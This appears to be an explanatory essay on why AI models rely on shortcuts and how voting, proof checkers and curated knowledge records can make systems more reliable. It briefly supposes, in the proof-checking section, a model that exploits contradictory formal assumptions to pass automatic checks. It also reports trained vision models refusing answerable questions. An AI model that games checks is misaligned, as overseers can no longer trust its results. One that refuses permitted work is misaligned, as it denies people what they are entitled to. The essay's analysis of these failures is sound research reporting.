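The researchers first confirmed that all five models could identify familiar subjects and give the usual counts from ordinary pictures with 100% accuracy. They then changed one detail in each picture, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

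| Subject | Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 91 birds and mammals | One extra leg | 2% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2% |
| Car and shoe logos | A different number of stripes, circles or other elements | 6% |
| National flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9% |
| Grids with a regular pattern | One cell breaks the pattern | 22% |
| Chess and Chinese chess positions | One piece removed or replaced | 26% |

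The published average is 17%, but it falls to about 11% without the yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing scores 50%. People who saw the animals for only two seconds counted the legs almost perfectly.

About three quarters of the models' answers matched the usual count or pattern. In repeated tests, two of the models gave their most frequent answer 93% of the time and stated an average confidence of 91%, but only 18% of their answers were right. These models would do well on outcome consistency, one of the Princeton measures of reliability, but very badly on calibration.

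The image encoder seems to have detected the extra legs. Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe on the encoder of a small open model, and the probe distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The full model was right only half the time because it nearly always answered "four". This resembles BERT's failure to use the grammar it had learned. But the probe's training pictures came from an image generator, so the probe may have detected traces of the editing as well as the legs.

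Better training can overcome much of this. Moondream-2B, a very small model that its developers had trained to count, got 74% of the animal questions right. GPT-5, a much larger and newer general model, got only 5% of them right, though it scored 85% on the chess positions.

### Newer models on the same problem

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 16 models, with 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. On multiple-choice questions, the models averaged 92% on the ordinary pictures and 50% on the altered ones. People scored 99% and 98%, though each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which removes most individual mistakes.

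Anthropic's Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures, at 97%, but only 48% on altered ones. Two open models with about 30 billion parameters scored 62% and 65% on the altered pictures, so a developer who needed a model for unusual pictures would have chosen the wrong one based on scores for ordinary pictures.

The models wrongly gave the usual number about two thirds of the time when the researchers removed something, such as one of an animal's legs, but between 22% and 36% of the time when they added something.

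The study's two commercial models, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are recent, but neither is its maker's strongest, and the researchers tested both with reasoning off. Turning reasoning on in four open models raised accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 percentage points. Warning all 16 models that some pictures were altered raised their average accuracy to 54%. These results make it unlikely that the problem has disappeared, but they don't measure how the best current systems perform at full effort.

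The size of the problem also depends on the subject. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 correctly answered 15% of counting questions about altered images, 32% of medical questions and 85% of industrial ones.

### Fire hydrants without a street

The models' tendency to give the usual number of legs could come from text, since any encyclopedia gives that number. Other shortcuts seem to come from the images themselves. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) found in *SpurLens* that Llama 3.2 recognised a fire hydrant 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It was also seven times more likely to report a hydrant that wasn't there if the picture showed a street.

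Their method searches for such cues automatically:

1. GPT-4 lists things that often appear near an object, such as a road near a hydrant.
2. An object detector ranks a large collection of photographs by how clearly each cue is present.
3. The model under test looks at the photographs with the highest and lowest rankings, and answers three differently worded questions about whether the object is there.
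4. The cue with the largest difference in the model's answers counts as the strongest shortcut for that object.

On a standard collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o mini recognised objects 88% of the time when the strongest cue was present and 68% when it was absent. Picking the largest of many differences exaggerates the effect somewhat, because some differences look large by chance, but a comparison with random rankings suggested that chance did not explain the main results. Telling the models about the misleading cues hardly helped.

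Hosseini and colleagues found similar biases when they tested an image encoder without the language model. The grid results in the study of altered pictures also suggest that the biases have a visual source. The researchers had invented the patterns, so the models could not have read about them, yet 43% of the answers followed the surrounding cells. Images therefore give a model new correlations to rely on as well as new evidence.

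### Answers about images that aren't there

A vision-language model may also answer without using an image. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching any image. On average, the models described details of the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it often named urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma. If a patient's photo failed to upload, someone could mistake such an answer for a real finding.

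They also ran four models on six standard tests of image and video understanding with the visual material removed. The models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy, partly by guessing. If a model scores 80% on a yes-or-no test with images, guessing without them would score about 50%, which is about 63% of its original accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from that test, it beat every leading vision model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Guessing can't explain this result, so the model must have used patterns in the wording and the answer choices. This shows that a system can pass the test without seeing the X-rays, but not that vision models ignore X-rays when they have them, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim that they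 do. As *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes, nobody can tell directly from an answer whether a model used the image. Comparing its answers with and without the image gives only indirect evidence.

### Why training permits this

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain the behaviour by the standard training penalty. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average penalty than the best model that uses it, by

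H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

Here H is the lowest average penalty any model can reach given the information after the bar. The difference is small when the question makes the answer easy to predict.

Suppose 99% of the dogs in the training pictures have four visible legs and 1% have three, and the picture always settles which. A model that looks can bring its penalty down to 0. A model that ignores the picture and gives "four" a probability of 99% has an average penalty of

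0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 4.61 = 0.056

If the question were whether a door is open, and half the doors were open, the penalty for ignoring the picture would be 0.69, about twelve times as large. Training therefore does little to make the model use the picture of the dog. Ordinary training data also pair every question with the right image, so the penalty doesn't depend on how the model answers when the image is missing or wrong.

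To fix this, the researchers added those cases to the training. They showed the model each training question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The model was supposed to decline to answer in the last three cases. They trained ten models this way in 15 runs. Before the training, when the image was unsuitable, the models answered as if they had evidence 45% to 88% of the time. Afterwards they did so 3% to 18% of the time, and most of the remaining errors involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

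General training in refusing did not have this effect, so the mismatched images seem to have caused the improvement. However, the trained models sometimes refused to answer even when the image matched the question. The rate of these refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs on the same model, so a developer would have to check each trained copy. The method also does not help with the five-legged dog, because that picture does show what the question asks about.

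### Robots that follow the camera angle

Robot policies learn shortcuts too, even though a robot's mistakes have physical effects, which connect it more closely to the world than a model that only processes images. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded robot tasks from many laboratories. When three of these policies were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulation, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead.

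The training data included both tasks, but from different laboratories. Each laboratory has its own robots, camera positions and backgrounds, and usually records only a few kinds of task. A policy can therefore recognise the laboratory from the picture and perform a task that is common there, without using the instruction.

Xing and colleagues calculate how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the viewpoint, predicts a relevant one, such as the task. For two equally large datasets that have no viewpoints or tasks in common, the strength on a scale from 0 to 1 is

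4 / (C + 4)

where C measures the variety within the datasets, in bits. If each dataset has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the strength is 1, so the viewpoint determines the task completely. Suppose instead that each has four viewpoints and four tasks, all equally common and freely combined. Each of these four sets of options adds 2 bits, so C is 8 and the strength falls to 1/3. More variety weakens the correlation, but the viewpoint still reveals which four tasks are possible. To remove the correlation, the datasets have to overlap.

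The researchers tested this with a real robot arm and π0, a policy that its developers had already trained on large robot datasets. They fine-tuned it on two sets of demonstrations. One paired viewpoint A with the first object, and the other paired viewpoint B with the second. When they asked for the second object from viewpoint A, the robot often went for the first. They then tried two remedies:

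| Fine-tuning data | Reliance on the viewpoint (0 is best) | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images of each scene from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

Digitally swapping objects between images also reduced reliance on the scene. These were small experiments with a few objects, and the researchers did not show that the remedies would work on the full collection.

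Adding variety carelessly can make a policy generalize worse. In one simulation, researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The policy's success on new combinations fell to zero because the viewpoint now identified the exact task.

### What intervention adds

On this evidence, training on images and robot actions adds new shortcuts as readily as it removes old ones. A camera does give a system information that text can't, such as the fact that the dog in a particular picture has five legs. Whether the system uses that information depends on whether its training data include cases where the usual answer is wrong.

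Passive observation provides such cases only by accident. In the robot experiment, the rules "follow the viewpoint" and "follow the instruction" fitted every demonstration in the original two sets equally well. More recordings of the same two arrangements would not have distinguished the rules. Filming the third object from both viewpoints did, because viewpoint A then appeared with two different tasks and the policy had to use the instruction to tell them apart.

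That was an intervention, meaning someone deliberately set one factor and left the others alone. If an experimenter set the cue in the first worked example by tossing a coin, the cue would no longer predict the label, so a learner would do best by following the cause.

Interventions also make for better tests. The photographs of hydrants away from streets may also differ from the others in, for example, lighting or the size of the hydrant, so the missing street may not be the only cause of the drop in recognition. Adding one leg to a picture of a dog comes much closer to changing only one thing.

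The robot policies learned by imitating recorded movements, so their training data came from someone else's actions, much as a language model's text does. The improvement came from how people arranged the scene, not from interventions by the policies themselves. The same method does not require a robot, as the training with blank and mismatched images shows. This weakens the claim that a system must have a body to overcome its shortcuts.

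A system that chose its own experiments could go further, because it could test a suspected cue without waiting for a person to collect the right data. GPT-6 Astra's results on the games of ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a model first trained on text can do this in simple environments. Such a system still has to pick the right thing to vary, and outside a game it can't vary everything. A robot can move its camera, but a hospital can't give people pneumonia to find out whether a classifier responds to the disease or the scanner. The hospital can edit the metal token out of the X-rays, but only if somebody has noticed it.

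## Voting and proof checking: reliable systems from unreliable models

Even if a model keeps its shortcuts, developers may be able to build a reliable system around it that catches its errors. Engineers have long built reliable systems from parts that sometimes fail. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out when this succeeds.

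### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Take three copies of a machine, give them the same input and accept the answer that at least two of them produce. If each copy is wrong with probability η and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3η² − 2η³

Three copies that are each wrong 10% of the time give a wrong majority 2.8% of the time. The device that counts the votes can also fail. If it does so with probability ε, the error rate becomes

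ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

which is 3.7% for ε = 1%. Von Neumann then considered what happens when a machine repeats such votes many times in a row. If ε is below 1/6, the error rate settles slightly above ε, at 1.03% for ε = 1%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts towards 50%, and the output is no better than a coin toss. His general construction needed better parts than this, with a failure rate below 0.73%.

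A machine of this kind can't be more reliable than its last part, because that part produces the output. To get past this limit, von Neumann replaced every wire with a large bundle of wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are. He applied this to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating every 5 microseconds, and assumed that its parts fail in 0.5% of operations. With 14,000 wires in each bundle, the computer would run for about eight hours between errors. With 17,500 wires, errors would be 1,600 times rarer.

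Von Neumann noted that this much copying was impractical, but his calculation shows how quickly redundancy can reduce errors if they are independent. His design repeatedly shuffled the wires in each bundle because errors could otherwise build up instead of cancelling out. He also called it unrealistic to assume that a part fails at the same rate whatever its input, and this assumption is clearly false for a language model that relies on a shortcut.

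### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a language model. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Earlier research had found that the leading models of the time usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

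The researchers' system has three components:

1. **Single moves.** Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt gives the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a procedure to follow. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model replies with the move and the new positions, which the system passes to the next call.
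2. **A vote on every move.** The system keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. The researchers used k = 3.
3. **Discarded replies.** The system throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, without trying to repair it. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones.

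With gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The prompt contained the method for solving the puzzle, so the model did not have to work it out. A short conventional program could also have solved the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they were testing whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can devise one. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, they also had the model decide how to divide up the task. With enough votes, the system solved all the test problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

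### How large a lead the vote needs

Suppose only two answers compete at each move, a correct one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p, and all votes are independent. Take any sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins, and switch every vote to the other answer. The correct answer now wins with the same lead. Because the new sequence has k more correct votes and k fewer wrong ones, it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as probable as the old one. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it gives the odds that the correct answer wins. The vote therefore errs with probability

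1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

For a model that gets 99% of moves right, the formula gives these results:

| Required lead (k) | Chance that a vote errs | Chance of 1,048,575 correct moves | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead from k = 3 to k = 4 takes a third more votes and increases the chance of success from 34% to 99%. For a task a thousand times longer, k = 5 would give about a 90% chance. A less accurate model needs a larger lead, but even a 90% accurate model would have a 98% chance of finishing the puzzle with k = 8. The model in the experiment was more than 99% accurate. At one error in 1,000 moves, k = 3 gives a 99.9% chance of success.

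Splitting the task into single moves is essential. A model with 99% accuracy per move would get all 100 moves in a run right only 37% of the time. The system would then need many more attempts to get enough matching answers, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

### When the votes share a mistake

The table assumes that the model has a 1% chance of error on every move. If the model were instead always wrong on the same 1% of moves, all the votes on those moves would agree on the wrong answer, and the system would make about 10,500 errors no matter how many votes it collected.

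Voting can even make errors more likely. Suppose that on one of the million moves, a shortcut leads the model to the wrong answer 60% of the time. With k = 4, the vote on that move is right only 16% of the time, so the chance of finishing the whole task without an error falls from 99% to 16%. With k = 10, it falls below 2%, because a larger k makes the vote more likely to pick the answer the model gives most often.

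Errors in the experiment were nearly but not fully independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, it never failed on the same move both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding long and malformed replies removed many of these double errors.

Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong replies that the researchers reproduce, the model treated the first disk in one list, disk 14, as the top one, so it treated placing disk 13 there as legal. The top disk was actually disk 2. The correct answer won because the model made this mistake in fewer than half of its replies. If most replies had contained it, the system would probably have failed.

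A common way to describe the cost of shared errors is the effective number of votes. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of ρ, then n votes concentrate around their average as closely as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes would. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6. At ρ = 0.1, even a thousand votes are worth only about ten. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of a mathematics competition for AI systems, tried to lower the correlation by telling each copy of a model to use a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. This did not solve the problem.

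The formula sometimes understates how well voting works. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a large enough committee reaches the right answer if the voters' accuracy never falls below one half on any kind of question. Correlation between voters then only increases the number of voters needed. Questions on which most voters are wrong limit the committee's accuracy no matter how many voters are added.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives a formula for that limit, which it credits to earlier research. Suppose a share ρ of the variation in a question's difficulty is common to all models and the rest is specific to each. If each model is wrong with probability α, the error rate of an infinitely large committee is

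Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For models that are each wrong 10% of the time, the limit is 1% if ρ is 0.3, 5% if ρ is 0.6 and 10% if ρ is 1.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using models from different companies makes errors independent. It took multiple-choice answers from two public rankings of models and, for every pair of models, examined the questions that both got wrong.

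| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong. As models improve, each makes fewer errors, but voting becomes less useful for catching the errors that remain.

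Shared errors also cause problems when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

The 60% and 42% don't measure how often two models fail on the same question, which also affects a vote. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer keys, where good models agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong. But a more recent paper, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), suggests that the problem persists. It found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would produce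 a correct majority 98% of the time.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This is weak evidence for the study's interpretation, which is that the models collectively know the answers. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

A committee of models can require more than a simple majority when a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection, as in code review. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 language models on four tasks to choose thresholds that account for shared errors. A stricter threshold makes the committee more cautious, but the committee will still approve a wrong answer if every member makes the same mistake.

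Voting therefore works best against random errors, such as the inconsistency between identical runs in the Princeton tests of agents. It also exposes guessed birthdays, because random guesses rarely match. It does little about a shortcut that most of the votes rely on. Catching the resulting errors takes a check that doesn't depend on the same correlation.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. A program then checks whether every step follows from the definitions, axioms and previously proved results. The outcome doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof, or on how many models find it convincing.

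A checker also makes better use of repeated attempts than a vote does. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in 10% of its attempts. A popular wrong argument could easily win a vote, but with a checker, one success is enough. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 90% after 22 attempts and 99% after 44. If every attempt fails, the system can report that it has found no proof. The accepted proofs would be valid even if the model had learned to write proofs entirely by imitation.

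This guarantee covers only the formal statement. A person or a model has to translate the original question into Lean, and the translation can be wrong. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this convention can prove a theorem that is true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic.

Another common danger is an assumption that nothing can satisfy. For example, "every even prime number greater than 2 has exactly 17 digits" is true because there are no such numbers. If someone accidentally includes similarly contradictory assumptions in a formal version of a hard problem, the proof becomes easy and the checker accepts it. A model that had learned to pass automatic checks by any available means could exploit such a mistake.

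The guarantee also depends on the checking program, which plays the same role as the last part in von Neumann's machine. Lean's designers keep its core small so that people can inspect it and write independent versions.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had produced solutions to ten long-standing problems. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten solutions came with Lean proofs and that the files contained no "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing proof. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock*, people helped translate the proofs into Lean, and experts still had to check whether the translations matched the original problems.

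A much larger release of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model followed on 6 October. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Only some of the results had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain mistakes.

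On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The company also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at the time of that report.

These corrections don't give an error rate, because they include only the errors people had found within a short time, and subtle errors can take much longer to find. The number of problems doesn't give a success rate either, because OpenAI published the results it considered significant, and one family can contain several proofs.

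International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had not endorsed the results, and that the company had not published its prompts. Readers can check a proof without the prompts, but would need them to repeat the experiment and measure how often the model fails.

The release shows that the same model can be reliable in one setting and not in another. If a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician mainly has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. Otherwise, they must check every step of the argument, because a single wrong sign can invalidate the result.

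### Putting unwritten knowledge into a form people can check

Most professional knowledge has no automatic checker like Lean. A programmer may have a good sense of which designs cause trouble without ever having written it down. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI systems learn a great deal of such implicit knowledge from their training data, and that their reliability is hardest to establish when they depend on it. Retrieval can show what a document contains but not whether the model reasoned well about it.

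They propose that AI systems turn this knowledge into "Knowledge Objects", short records that people can inspect and correct. Each contains a claim, the evidence for it, the conditions under which it applies and a note of who has checked it. The systems would draft these records from their work with users.

In their example, an AI assistant advises programmers not to share a single database connection across a busy web service. The record limits the claim to one kind of software handling more than 100 requests per second, and cites 12 reports of past failures. A senior engineer, Alice, approves the claim for web services. Six weeks later, her colleague Bob finds an exception and adds it to the record, so the next programmer who asks gets the advice along with its evidence and known limits.

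Liu and colleagues respond to several objections, including that people can't check everything an AI system produces. They answer that experts can review important claims while others are labeled "unvalidated", and that one check can serve many users. If 100 programmers each spent 10 minutes checking the same advice, they would spend nearly 17 hours in total. One careful two-hour review, plus a minute for each programmer to read the record, would take less than four hours.

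Liu and colleagues argue that a model can't reliably detect errors it makes consistently, and that a person must still take responsibility in high-stakes work. This is their reply to the objection that AI systems will learn to check themselves.

The proposal could expose some shortcuts. If a model advised against shared connections because that warning is common in its training text, writing down the conditions for the advice would prompt an engineer to ask whether they hold in this case. But Liu and colleagues present no experiment, and a readable record may not reveal how the model reached its answer. A user could have a sound, approved record while the model still followed a shortcut in cases the record doesn't cover.

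People can also approve false claims, as they did with Clever Hans. A record is more trustworthy if someone has tested its claim under changed conditions, as Pfungst did, than if several people have found it plausible.

### Where no cheap checker exists

How far a surrounding system can make up for an unreliable model depends on what a cheap check can establish:

| Task | Cheap check | What remains unchecked |
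|---|---|---|
| One move in the Towers of Hanoi | A short program applies the rules | Nothing important |
| A formal proof | Lean checks each step | Whether the statement says what was meant |
| A computer program | Automatic tests | Situations the tests leave out |
| A legal citation | Look up the case | Whether the case supports the claim |
| A stranger's birthday | Look up a record, if there is one | Whether the record is right |
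| A diagnosis from an X-ray | None that is generally sufficient | Whether the patient has the disease |

In the first row, writing the check takes almost as much work as writing a program that solves the puzzle, so the language model adds little practical value. The other rows are more typical of the work people want from AI systems. Their checks usually cover one part of the task, and someone has to judge the rest.

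Breaking the work into smaller steps can help because some steps may be easy to check. For a legal brief, a program can confirm that every cited case exists and that every quotation appears in the case cited for it. The lawyer can then spend their time checking whether the cases support the argument. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether every important task can be divided into steps that a model usually gets right.

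Debate between models is a less certain substitute. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) analyses when networks of models can correct errors, but excludes general debate from its results because the messages can be persuasive and confident but wrong.

Research mathematics is also hard to check without formal proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted ten research-level problems set by specialists as a challenge. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. That review can take months or years for a major result, while the average result in the October release took the equivalent of about three hours of computing with ChatGPT Pro.
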